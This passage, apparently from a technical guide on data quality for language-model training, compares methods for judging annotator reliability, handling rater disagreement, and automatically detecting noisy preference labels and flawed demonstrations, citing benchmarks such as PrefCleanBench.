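Each document appeared in about 52 comparisons, whereas an answer in a preference dataset may appear in only one. One comparison isn't enough to score an answer, so a reward model that reads the text has to supply the score. Researchers are still developing ways to estimate each rater's quality from comparisons. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) does this with a Bayesian version of the Bradley-Terry model, and *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical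 Guarantees* (2026) still uses Crowd-BT as a baseline.

### The lone expert

The literature seems to disagree on whether these models would identify one good pharmacist among weaker contributors. *Graph Mining Meets Crowdsourcing* (2019) warns that most methods for combining labels implicitly strengthen the majority's answers and fail when the majority is wrong. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proves that Dawid and Skene's method can succeed where a simple majority vote fails. In a crowd of 10,000 people where 100 are perfect experts and everybody else guesses, a majority vote is wrong on about 16% of items. With far fewer experts, the vote is little better than guessing, but Dawid and Skene's method can still find the right answers because the experts consistently agree with one another.

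Both are right, because the result depends on how the weaker contributors go wrong and how many experts there are. If the weaker contributors guess, two or more experts can be identified from the labels, but a single expert can't, because she agrees with each guesser half the time, just as the guessers agree with each other.

If the other contributors share a misconception, the pharmacist looks less accurate than they do. Suppose she and four others give the same correct answers on 80% of pairs, and on the remaining 20% she is right while the four all make the same mistake. The algorithm estimates the four's accuracy at 100% and hers at 80%, and it overrules her on the pairs the developer hired her to judge.

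*Graph Mining Meets Crowdsourcing* describes a method that gives small groups of experts more weight by having people vote on sets of questions instead of single ones. Two experts who are each right 95% of the time will give identical answers to a set of five two-way questions about 61% of the time, while two guessers will only do so 3% of the time. But this method also needs more than one expert, and people who share a misconception will give the same answers to whole sets too.

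The developer needs outside information about which labelers are experts. It can come from difficult questions with known answers or from a second specialist who labels some of the same pairs. Without either, it would be safer to send a specialist's dissenting label to a reviewer than to have software discard it because she was outvoted.

### Disagreement as information

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual labels behind two public datasets released in 2024. In MultiPref, contributors compared two answers directly and could declare a tie. In HelpSteer2, they rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers took the difference between the ratings. The researchers counted a pair as divided if contributors disagreed about which answer was better, unless everyone had chosen a tie or only a slight preference.

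| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| People per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Divided pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with strong preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |

This kappa penalises disagreements by the square of their distance on the rating scale, so these values aren't directly comparable with the 0.46 in the earlier example. They are still low, and a developer who required a kappa of 0.6 or 0.8 would reject both datasets.

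Zhang and colleagues then read a sample of the pairs people disagreed on and recorded possible reasons for the disagreement. They developed their categories from 100 pairs in each dataset. The next table leaves out some less common causes, but its columns still add up to more than 100% because a pair can have several causes.

| Likely cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
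| The user's request was unclear | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, for instance in poems | 14% | 22% |
| How much knowledge the answer assumes | 10% | 10% |
| Two refusals with different wording | 20% | 0% |
| An error in one of the answers | 14% | 24% |

This analysis is the source of the earlier figure that pure error accounts for fewer than 25% of disagreements. It is good evidence that people disagree over style, but it probably understates carelessness, because the researchers could see how two answers differed but not what a contributor was thinking. Almost any two answers differ in length, so a careless click can easily be mistaken for a preference for brevity. Three of the researchers sorted the same 50 new pairs from each dataset, and their kappa was just under 0.6.

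It helps to check whether the disagreement follows a pattern. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the causes into those in the data, the task and the annotator, and separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it can't. If the same contributor consistently prefers the shorter answer, that is probably taste. If contributors disagree mainly on one kind of request, the instructions may need another sentence. A contributor who dissents on pairs with nothing in common is more likely to be careless, and the developer should test that person with known-answer questions.

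How to handle a disagreement also depends on its subject. Two pharmacists who disagree about the maximum dose should look it up, and at least one of them will have to change their answer. If they disagree about whether a warning sounds patronising, the developer should keep both opinions.

When people disagree about an item, many developers discard it. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with high disagreement, keeping about 10,000 of the 12,000 pairs. Taking the majority label is more common, but it turns a vote of three to one into the same training label as a vote of four to none. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, four separate labels split three to one fit best when the scores of the two responses differ by about 1.1, which corresponds to a 75% preference. Training on only the majority label would keep widening that gap without limit.

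Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict HelpSteer2's five-point ratings after combining the contributors' labels. The model scored pairs of answers that strongly divided people much like pairs where people agreed that one answer was better. The average gap between the two answers' scores was 1.34 points when people were strongly divided and 1.57 when they agreed, compared with 0.86 when most people called the answers equal.

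Keeping every label was not enough to fix this. An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score, so a small gap between two scores can mean either that everyone found the answers equally good or that people were split. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer. They tested how often each model ranked a randomly chosen pair that divided people as more divisive than one on which people agreed. Guessing would score 50%. Ordinary reward models scored between 40% and 49%, and the best of the new models scored 65%. A different new model picked the preferred answer as accurately as the ordinary ones did. A score of 65% is too low to decide automatically which pairs are divisive, but it may be good enough to choose which pairs to send to more people.

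### Paying people for matching their peers

Overlap also allows a developer to pay for careful work without an answer key. Liu and colleagues cite several contracts that compare different annotators' work, including one that Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed in 2013. A contributor earns a point for matching a randomly chosen colleague on a shared item. The developer then subtracts the amount of matching to expect by chance, which it calculates from the labels the two people gave on other items:

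payment = match on the shared item − chance of a match, judged from other items

The subtraction removes the reward for always clicking the answer on the left. The table shows the average payment per item when both people follow the same strategy and the order of the answers is random.

| What both contributors do | Actual matches | Matches expected by chance | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
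| Read both answers carefully | 73% | 50% | 0.23 |
| Guess | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always click on the left | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Always pick the longer answer | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The last row shows the weakness. Contributors who all pick the longer answer earn more than twice as much as those who read carefully, and they finish sooner. If the longer answer is better in half the pairs, someone who does this alone earns nothing, because he matches a careful colleague only half the time. But once enough people follow the rule, a careful reader earns less than they do. They don't need to coordinate, since length is an obvious thing for tired people to go by.

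Under this scheme, an expert also loses money on every pair where she knows something her colleagues don't. For specialist work, a developer should base only a small part of pay on peer matching and use it alongside known-answer questions.

### How much to overlap

Three labels on each of 100,000 pairs cost three times as much as one. If the first two people agree, a third can't change the majority, so a developer should ask for a third label only when the first two disagree. With 73% agreement, that takes 227,000 labels instead of 300,000.

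Even so, the money may be better spent on labeling new pairs. A single contributor with 84% accuracy has a noise rate of 16%, and a majority vote of three such contributors reduces it to 7%. By the earlier formula for the value of noisy labels, 300,000 single labels on different pairs are worth about 138,000 clean ones, while 100,000 pairs with three labels each are worth about 74,000. The comparison assumes that errors are random and that new pairs cost little, since a language model can usually generate them. Giving the same item to several people makes more sense for a test set, where each wrong label distorts the results, or for a subject with few suitable questions.

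Giving a fraction of the items to more than one person is enough for most quality control. Suppose 100 contributors label 1,000 pairs each, and a random 10% of those pairs get a second label from a different contributor. The 10,000 extra labels add 10% to the cost and measure the project's overall agreement to within one percentage point. Each contributor takes part in about 200 comparisons, which is plenty to spot someone who always guesses, because their agreement with colleagues would be about 50% instead of 73%. Someone who pays attention to 80% of items and guesses on the rest would score about 68%, which 200 comparisons can't reliably distinguish from 73%.

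Having several experts write the same demonstration is as impractical as having one expert write it twice. The developer can instead have two reviewers independently judge one lawyer's document, which takes four hours, rather than pay a second lawyer to write another version.

According to Passonneau and Carpenter, researchers usually measure agreement on a sample and then have one person label each remaining item. They point out that few check whether the sample represents the rest. As with known-answer questions, the developer should spread the shared items over the whole project and leave them unmarked. It should also draw them at random and rotate who shares items with whom. If Ana only ever shares items with Ben, the developer can tell from their labels that they disagree, but not which of them is usually wrong.

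## Scoring every preference label with a model

Overlapping labels take up people's time, so most projects can collect them for only a fraction of the data. A model can check every label cheaply. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) puts the cost of judging all 160,000 training pairs in HH-RLHF with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, at about $350, or a fifth of a cent per pair.

The result is a list of suspect labels. The developer can remove those pairs or flip their labels without further human review. Whether this helps depends on how often the contributor and the model were each wrong.

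### How a model finds suspect labels

The **reward gap** is the score a reward model gives to the answer the contributor chose, minus the score it gives to the rejected answer. With the earlier warfarin scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, the gap is 1 if the contributor chose A and −1 if the contributor chose B. A negative gap means the reward model's scores contradict the label.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order. For every pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's and averaged this gap across the models. A reward model can score the rejected answer higher even when it was trained on that label, because one label has little influence beside thousands of others about similar answers. In one pair, a user asks how to study for a test,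 and the contributor chose "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of study advice. The average gap was −5.86. For another pair, two almost identical questions about a running routine, it was 0.003.

About 25% of the training pairs had a negative average gap. To test the method, Wang and colleagues sorted a separate set of pairs by gap and had GPT-4 label them. GPT-4's label matched the human label on 96% of the 500 pairs with the highest gaps, 54% of those with gaps near zero and 16% of the 500 with the lowest. The pattern is strong, but it only shows agreement between two kinds of model.

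Yeh and Li used a committee of six public reward models with high scores on RewardBench. Each model votes against a label if it scores the rejected answer higher than the chosen one. The strict version flags a label only if all six models vote against it, and the majority version flags it if at least four do.

Suppose that each of the six reward models picks the right answer on 80% of pairs and that their mistakes are independent. The majority version then flags 90% of wrong labels and only 2% of correct ones. The strict version flags almost no correct labels but finds only 26% of the wrong ones. If all six models make the same mistakes, either version flags 80% of wrong labels and 20% of correct ones, as a single reward model would. In a dataset with 10% wrong labels, 85% of the labels the majority version flags are actually wrong if the models' mistakes are independent, and 31% if they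 are identical. Public reward models probably fall between these two cases, because many of them were trained on the same datasets.

**An LLM judge.** The developer gives a language model the request and both answers and asks which is better. Yeh and Li had GPT-4o score each answer from 1 to 10 and counted the label as wrong if the rejected answer scored higher. They put the two answers in random order, because judges can favour one position. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) had GPT-4 label each HH-RLHF pair four times to find ambiguous pairs. Two votes each way suggest the answers are close in quality. Four matching votes can still be wrong, because the same model will repeat any bias it has.

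**Confident learning.** *Confident Learning* (2019) describes a way to find wrong labels in any dataset with a fixed set of categories, and the open-source library Cleanlab implements it. In outline, the software does the following:

1. It splits the data into, say, five parts, trains a classifier on four of them and predicts the labels in the fifth. It repeats this until every item has a prediction from a classifier that never saw its label.
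2. For each label, it averages the probability that the classifier gives to that label on the items that carry it. This average becomes the label's threshold.
3. It flags an item if the probability of a different label reaches that label's threshold.
4. It counts the flags in each direction to estimate how often each true label turns into each recorded one.

For example, suppose answers are labelled "good" or "bad", and the classifier gives "bad" an average probability of 70% on the answers labelled bad. The software then flags an answer labelled good if the classifier gives "bad" a probability of 75%, but not if the probability is 60%. The thresholds compensate for a classifier that is generally too confident or too cautious.

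The method found many label errors in public collections of photographs, handwritten digits and product reviews, where most items have a right answer. But *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that even in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the errors the method flagged did not match the ones people recognised.

### A test of 13 cleaning methods

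PrefCleanBench, Yeh and Li's benchmark, compares 13 ways to clean preference data. Eight of them remove or flip labels that fail one of four checks: the reward gap averaged over eight models, the strict committee, the majority committee, and the LLM judge.

The other five methods use rules of thumb about the text. Two keep 6,000 requests, chosen for complexity or variety, and ignore the labels. Three use a ratio that measures how much the request helps a language model predict the answer. One removes pairs whose chosen answer has an unsuitable ratio. The remaining two compare the ratios of the chosen and rejected answers, then remove or flip the pairs with the smallest difference.

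For each method, Yeh and Li cleaned four public datasets, fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama3-8B on the chosen answers, and then trained it with DPO. A reward model outside the committee scored the finished model's answers. The table gives the average scores, which are comparable only within a column. HH-RLHF is listed in the benchmark as Anthropic-HH.

| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
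|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| LLM judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| LLM judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Committee, all six, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Committee, all six, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Committee, majority, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
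| Committee, majority, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Keep complex requests | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Keep varied requests | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |
| Prediction ratio, remove | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
| Difference in ratio, remove | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 |
| Difference in ratio, flip | 5.33 | 4.07 | 5.23 | 5.50 |

Removing labels by majority vote was the only method that raised the score on all four datasets. Removing the labels that GPT-4o rejected raised it on three but lowered the HelpSteer2 score from 6.51 to 5.66. Removing labels beat flipping them in 16 of 20 direct comparisons. Flipping beat no cleaning in only 3 of 20, once by a trivial amount.

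Yeh and Li also tried majority removal with eight training algorithms, and it raised the score in 30 of 32 combinations of algorithm and dataset. One of the algorithms was robust DPO, so cleaning can add to the benefit of a noise-tolerant loss. With four other base models, majority removal improved every result on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF but only three of the eight results on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 probably had less room for improvement because its public version already excludes the pairs people disagreed on most.

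On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the labels that all six reward models rejected cut the score from 6.32 to 3.27, while removing the labels that a majority rejected raised it to 8.48. This is hard to explain, because the second group includes every label in the first. Two additional scoring models showed the same pattern, so the finished models did differ, but it isn't clear that the removed labels were the reason. Until somebody repeats the training runs, the size of the difference between 8.48 for removal and 3.18 for flipping is too uncertain for a developer to give it much weight.

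A higher score is also weak evidence that a method found wrong labels. On HH-RLHF, the two methods that ignore labels scored 6.72 and 6.77 with only 6,000 requests, higher than both the reward gap and the LLM judge. None of the 13 methods removes pairs at random, so the benchmark can't show how much of a gain comes from training on less data.

The scoring may favour some methods too. The committee's members and the scoring model are all public reward models, so the committee may remove the same pairs that the scoring model would mark down. One of the two additional scoring models belongs to the same family as a committee member. For a second measure, GPT-4o compared the answers of models trained on cleaned and original data on 200 prompts, using the same instructions it had used to clean the labels. This measure counts ties as successes, so a model that is no better can still exceed 50%.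 On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods scored at least 58%, although ten lowered the average reward.

Using GPT-4o as both cleaner and scorer doesn't guarantee a good result, since its own removals scored only 47% on HelpSteer2. Yeh and Li report high agreement between GPT-4o's verdicts and human ones on 50 examples, but the check covered only one method on one dataset. They acknowledge that they could not measure recall, the share of wrong labels that a method flags, because nobody has established which labels are wrong.

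### Removing a label or flipping it

Flipping the flagged labels helps only if more than half of them are wrong, because otherwise it creates at least as many errors as it corrects. Removing them is less risky, since removing a correct label loses data but doesn't add an error.

By the earlier formula for the value of noisy labels, 100,000 labels of which 20% are wrong are worth about 36,000 clean ones. The next table shows what happens if a model flags 25,000 of the 100,000 labels, at different levels of precision (the share of flagged labels that are wrong).

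| Precision | Worth after flipping, in clean labels | Worth after removal, in clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| 60% | 49,000 | 56,000 |
| 80% | 81,000 | 75,000 |

Flipping is the better choice at 80% precision, but at 40% it leaves the data worse than before. These figures are rough because the formula assumes that the remaining errors are random.

Precision is often low because a label can be unreliable without being a mistake. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, read a sample of HH-RLHF pairs and found six sources of unreliable labels. Only one is plain error, as when a contributor preferred an answer about board games although the user had asked for other date ideas. Even that example is debatable, since the user wrote "any others" and may have meant other board games.

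The remaining sources are personal taste, different criteria, different thresholds for the same criterion, two harmful answers, and two answers that are false or irrelevant. Yeh and colleagues attributed 28% of the disagreements among their own readers to taste, 29% to different criteria and 37% to different thresholds. If both answers explain how to cheat on an exam, flipping the label trains the model toward the other set of cheating instructions.

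Yeh and Li found a similar problem when they read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority had flagged. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Flipping the label of such a pair, instead of removing the pair, keeps the poor prompt in the data and may also reverse a correct label.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) reported in *RLTHF* that flipping worked. They trained a reward model on the human labels and flipped every label with a negative gap, which came to 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries. They then used DPO to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, separately on the original labels and on the labels after flipping. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each trained model's answers with those from before preference training. Flipping raised the win rate from 51.0% to 55.7% on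 HH-RLHF and from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR. With 4,000 test prompts, the TL;DR gain is small enough to be chance.

Part of the conflict comes from the choice of dataset. Flipping by majority vote also helped on HH-RLHF in PrefCleanBench, and Wang and colleagues improved a reward model by flipping the 20% of HH-RLHF labels with the lowest gaps. The crowd workers who labelled HH-RLHF agreed with Anthropic's researchers on only about 63% of pairs, so a larger share of its flagged labels may be wrong. In PrefCleanBench, flipping did worst on PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2, which Xu and colleagues did not test.

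But the most similar experiments still disagree. Flipping by reward gap on HH-RLHF lowered the score from 6.00 to 5.25 in PrefCleanBench. There are several possible reasons:

- Yeh and Li calculated the gap from models trained with DPO, while Xu and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model, which may have been more accurate.
- PrefCleanBench flips a fixed share of the labels, whether or not the gap is negative.
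- In PrefCleanBench, flipping also changes which answers the model imitates during supervised fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues compared both versions with the same fine-tuned model, so flipping affected only the preference training.

Neither paper tested these explanations. Xu and colleagues also didn't try removing flagged pairs, which beat flipping their labels in four of the five comparisons on HH-RLHF in PrefCleanBench. Removal is therefore the safer default. A developer who wants to flip labels should first have people read a random sample of the flagged pairs to measure what share are mislabeled.

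### Why published noise rates are not error rates

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* lists estimated noise rates for five public datasets: 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% for HelpSteer, 6.1% for UltraFeedback, 39% for HH-RLHF and 48% for SHP. Each rate is the share of labels that Cleanlab flagged because they did not match a classifier's predictions, and the paper presents no human check of whether the flagged labels were wrong.

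A model can disagree with many labels even when the labelers were careful. Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers agreed only 63% of the time, so a model that perfectly reproduced the researchers' choices would have contradicted about 37% of the crowd workers' labels. Some of those labels are mistakes, but others reflect taste or different criteria.

A weak classifier also produces a high estimated noise rate. If it learned nothing useful, its probabilities would scatter around 50%, the thresholds would also be near 50%, and it would flag about half of all labels even if every label were correct. The 48% estimated for SHP is close to that level.

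The labels differ between datasets. For HelpSteer, the paper's experiments classify single answers as above or below the median for helpfulness, and for PKU-SafeRLHF they classify the severity of harm. The paper's figure for HH-RLHF covers 321,600 samples, twice the 160,800 training pairs, so the classifier apparently received each answer alone, labeled "chosen" or "rejected". If a contributor compared two excellent answers, one of them had to be labeled "rejected". A classifier given only that answer may well predict "chosen", and the resulting flag would not show whether the contributor had been careful.

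So these figures don't show that HH-RLHF's annotators made ten times as many errors as HelpSteer's. The figures also depend on the method, since the reward gap contradicted about 25% of HH-RLHF labels and Cleanlab contradicted 39%. The choice of method matters because the paper uses Cleanlab's estimate to set how much data its own training method leaves out.

People have to review random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged labels to estimate the overall error rate. Suppose they find that 40% of the flagged labels in HH-RLHF are wrong and 10% of the unflagged ones are. With 39% of the labels flagged, the overall error rate would be 0.39 × 40% + 0.61 × 10%, or about 22%.

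### Biases of LLM judges

The LLM judge that did poorly in PrefCleanBench was GPT-4o, and newer judges are much more accurate. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges, partly on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.31, GPT-5.4 had 0.61 and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.88. If the correct answer appears equally often in each position, these judges picked it about 65%, 80% and 94% of the time. A 2026 judge might therefore do better on PrefCleanBench, although accuracy on questions with correct answers doesn't show that a judge is good at assessing matters of taste.

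Recent studies disagree about whether judges still favour long answers. *Reliability without Validity* measured a very small length bias, at most about 0.01, in all 21 judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of the judges it tested favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones. That study included answers padded with filler and answers with some content cut. Three judges favoured longer answers regardless of content, whereas Claude and GPT-4o tended to penalise filler and reward completeness. Both findings could be correct, because *Reliability without Validity* used one rubric and one measure of length, and warns against generalising from its result.

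*MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested models that judge answers to questions about images as well as text. It gave them pairs of answers with the same meaning, one wordier than the other, and found that length affected their verdicts more than position did. A developer can run the same test on its own judge by padding some answers from the project and checking whether the verdicts change.

Judges can also favour their own answers. A judge may score its answers highly simply because they are good, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared each judge's verdicts with those of a panel of three other models. Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters overstated its own win rate by 41.7 percentage points, the 14-billion version by 2.1, and a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters by 4.8. The panel was an imperfect reference, since it matched people's choices on 74 of 100 pairs.

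Style seems to explain part of self-preference. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same style, one small model's bias fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. Self-preference matters most for cleaning preference labels when the two answers in a pair come from different models, because it gives neither answer an advantage when both come from the same model.

### Mistakes that the model shares with contributors

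A model that checks preference labels is least useful when it has the same bias as the people who wrote them. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that an answer's assertiveness distorts people's perception of how many factual errors it contains. A reward model trained on those people's choices can learn to score assertive answers highly. If it does, its scores will support the label when a contributor picks a confident but false answer.

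In the earlier example of 100,000 pairs, the longer answer is better in half of them, and 10,000 labels wrongly favour the longer answer. Suppose an LLM judge is always right when the longer answer is better, but wrongly picks the longer answer in 20% of the other pairs. If its mistakes fall on the same 10,000 pairs, it agrees with every label and flags none. If its mistakes are independent of the contributors' mistakes, it flags 8,000 of the wrong labels, but also 8,000 correct labels that favour the shorter answer.

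Flipping all 16,000 flagged labels corrects 8,000 and makes another 8,000 wrong, so 10,000 are still wrong. Removing the flagged labels instead lowers the error rate from 10% to 2.4%. But longer answers now win 62% of the remaining comparisons, up from 60%, because the judge also removed many good examples in which the shorter answer won. A developer should therefore look at how many labels the judge flagged and also compare how often the longer answer wins before and after cleaning.

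### Minority views and difficult pairs

Even an unbiased detector can turn a legitimate split of opinion into near-certainty, as a noise-tolerant loss can. If 70% of competent pharmacists prefer a detailed warning about warfarin, an accurate reward model scores it higher, so every label for a short warning has a negative gap and cleaning removes them all. Yeh and Li warn that automated cleaning may remove minority viewpoints, but their scores can't be used to detect when this happens, because the model that calculates them gives each answer a single number.

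Difficult pairs are at risk for a similar reason. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, tracked how well a reward model predicted each label over repeated passes through the data. They called a pair robust if the model learned it easily, non-robust if the model kept getting it wrong, and ambiguous if the model's predictions fluctuated. When they read the ambiguous pairs, they found that many would also be hard for people to judge.

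They then trained reward models on different parts of the data and used each to train a language model. With the full dataset, the language model's answers to requests for help beat reference answers 32% of the time and lost 25% of the time. With only robust pairs, the answers won 41% of the time and lost 22%, even though the reward model was trained on half as much data. With only ambiguous pairs, they won 25% and lost 47%.

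Discarding difficult pairs can help with everyday requests. In expert work, though, a reward model, like majority voting, can treat a label that reflects specialist knowledge as an error. A test on general requests wouldn't show what the developer lost by discarding such labels.

### Detectors trained on the data they check

A reward model that filters its own training data tends to keep the labels that match its current mistakes, and the next round of training reinforces those mistakes. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by training two reward models together, with each choosing the labels that the other learned from. They also ordered the pairs from easy to difficult.

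When 40% of the labels in HH-RLHF were randomly flipped, an ordinary reward model scored 64.4% on RewardBench. A model that filtered its own data reached 67.6%, even though that method is circular, and two models that checked each other reached 74.4%. Random flips are an easy case, however. If most contributors favour long answers, both reward models will learn to do the same, and checking each other won't correct it.

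Xu and colleagues tested whether repeated cleaning could improve labels without human help. They trained a reward model on labels from a language model, used it to select cleaner data, and repeated the process. After five rounds, accuracy had risen only from 75.0% to 75.7%. When people also corrected some of the labels in each round, it reached 87.7%. They measured accuracy against human labels, some of which an earlier reward model had flipped, so the figures partly measure agreement with a model.

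A developer can get a more independent measure by reversing the labels on some pairs with established answers and counting how many of the reversed labels the detector flags. Reversing only random pairs would overstate how well the detector works, so the test should also include reversals that all favour longer or more confident answers, and specialist questions that the model is likely to get wrong.

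## Automated checks on written demonstrations

Software can flip a preference label that it flags as probably wrong, because the label has only two possible values. A written demonstration can't be corrected that way. If a pharmacist's answer about warfarin is wrong, someone has to find the bad sentence and write a better one, or the developer has to discard the answer. A demonstration also contains far more to judge. A legal memo can run to thousands of words and contain a single mistake, in an area of law that the contributor knows better than the reviewer.

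Software can check a demonstration by running it, testing it against fixed rules, measuring how predictable its words are, or having a language model grade it. A language model can also list possible faults for a person to check.

### Tests, proof checkers and source checks

When a demonstration contains something a computer can run, running it is usually the check that takes the least work. Software can run a program on test inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. For a mathematical proof in a formal language, a proof checker tests whether every step follows from the rules. A format check tests whether a file opens, has the required sections and stays within its length limit. A source check looks up each citation and searches the cited source for the quoted words. Each check returns a pass or a fail, often with the line that caused the failure.

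A demonstration can pass an automated check and still be flawed. Suppose a pharmacist writes a program that calculates a dose from body weight, and the tests cover only adults of 50, 70 and 90 kilograms. The program can pass even if it gives infants ten times the right dose. Similarly, a proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the contributor translated the original problem correctly. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) could guarantee that the quotations in a Google DeepMind fact-checking tool came from the cited web pages, but they still warned users that the evidence might be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant.

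Tests can also reject good work. A test that expects "5 mg" will fail a program that prints "5.0 mg". People should therefore read a sample of the failures as well as a sample of the passes.

Even correct work varies in its value for training. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (2026) scored the structure of step-by-step records from successful coding-agent runs and fine-tuned a model on different selections of these records, all the same size.

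| Successful records used for training | Test tasks solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 24.4% |
| Random | 24.8% |
| Shortest | 24.2% |
| Lowest quality scores | 21.8% |
| Highest quality scores, with the same mix of lengths as the random selection | 27.0% |

The differences between the top three rows are too small to mean much. But training on the lowest-scoring records made the model worse than no training, even though all of them had passed. The records came from software agents, so the size of the effect may differ for people's work. The cause probably applies to people's work too, since a programmer can also reach the right result after an aimless search, and a model that imitates the demonstration learns to search aimlessly too.

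### How predictable the answer is

Most expert writing cannot be checked by running it, but a likelihood measure needs only the demonstration and a language model. The best-known such measure is instruction-following difficulty, which *From Quantity to Quality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced for selecting training examples from large datasets.

As the model reads the answer, it gives a probability to each word before seeing it, and the word's loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. Let L(A | Q) be the average loss over the answer when the model has read the question first, and L(A) the average when it has not. Then

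instruction-following difficulty = L(A | Q) / L(A)

Suppose the pharmacist's answer has an average loss of 2.0 on its own and 1.2 after the question. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 14% and 30% per word. The score is 1.2/2.0, or 0.6. A score near 1 means the question hardly helped the model predict the answer. Li and colleagues regard such examples as the most instructive, because the model has not yet learned to connect that kind of question with its answer.

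A score above 1 means that the question made the answer harder to predict, which suggests that the two don't belong together. If a contributor pasted an answer about antibiotics under the warfarin question, the model's loss on the answer might be 2.0 without the question and 2.1 with it. The score would be 1.05, and the software would discard the item. Li and colleagues first trained the model briefly on 1,000 varied examples, then scored the whole dataset, removed everything above 1 and kept the 5% or 10% with the highest remaining scores.

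The later paper *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) calculates the score from perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) instead of the loss itself, so the pharmacist's answer scores 0.45 instead of 0.6. The cut-off at 1 still removes the same items, but the ranking can change. For example, an answer with losses of 0.3 and 0.6 ranks below the pharmacist's under the original formula (0.5 against 0.6) and above it under the newer one (0.74 against 0.45).

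Neither version can detect a wrong dose. In a 200-word answer, a wrong number that is ten times less probable than the right one adds about 0.01 to the average loss, so the pharmacist's score would rise from 0.600 to 0.606 at most. A useless answer can also score very well. An answer that says to consult a professional because everyone's circumstances differ is nearly as predictable without the question as with it, so it might score 0.95 and count as highly instructive. *T-SHIRT* (2025), whose measure scores only selected words, gives an example of an answer that ranks high on the ordinary measure and low on the selective one.

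*MIRA* (2026), which studied data for an earlier stage of training, found that perplexity dropped sharply as texts got longer. Dividing one loss by another may cancel some of this effect, but comparing scores only between demonstrations of similar length is safer.

### Grades from a language model

A language model can take an answer's content into account when grading it. *AlpaGasus* (2023) gave ChatGPT each instruction with its answer, asked for a score from 0 to 5, and trained only on items that scored above a threshold.

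The threshold matters more for expert work than for cheap data. Take 1,000 demonstrations of which 100 are bad, and two invented thresholds:

| | Bad items removed | Good items removed | Error rate in what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 60 | 135 | 5.0% |
| Higher threshold | 80 | 450 | 4.3% |

Raising the threshold removes 20 more bad demonstrations and 315 more good ones. At six hours each, those good ones took experts 1,890 hours to write. *AlpaGasus* could use a strict threshold without wasting expert work because a language model had written its data. A developer who has paid for expert work should send demonstrations with low grades to a reviewer instead of discarding them automatically, unless the grader has proved very accurate on that kind of task.

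The grader also has to be competent in the subject. It will detect an incoherent answer more reliably than a plausible but wrong dose, and it may give a low score to an unusual recommendation that the pharmacist was hired to supply. Very long work can also be impossible for it to score. In the *MIRA* comparison, the automatic scorer DataMan returned no score for the longest texts because they exceeded its input limit.

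LLM judges can favour length or their own style, as with preference labels. To test for this, a developer can have a model rephrase 50 approved demonstrations without changing their substance, then plant a factual error in another copy of each. If the grades rise for the rephrased copies and stay the same for the copies with errors, the judge is responding mainly to style.

### Whether a small selected set beats a large one

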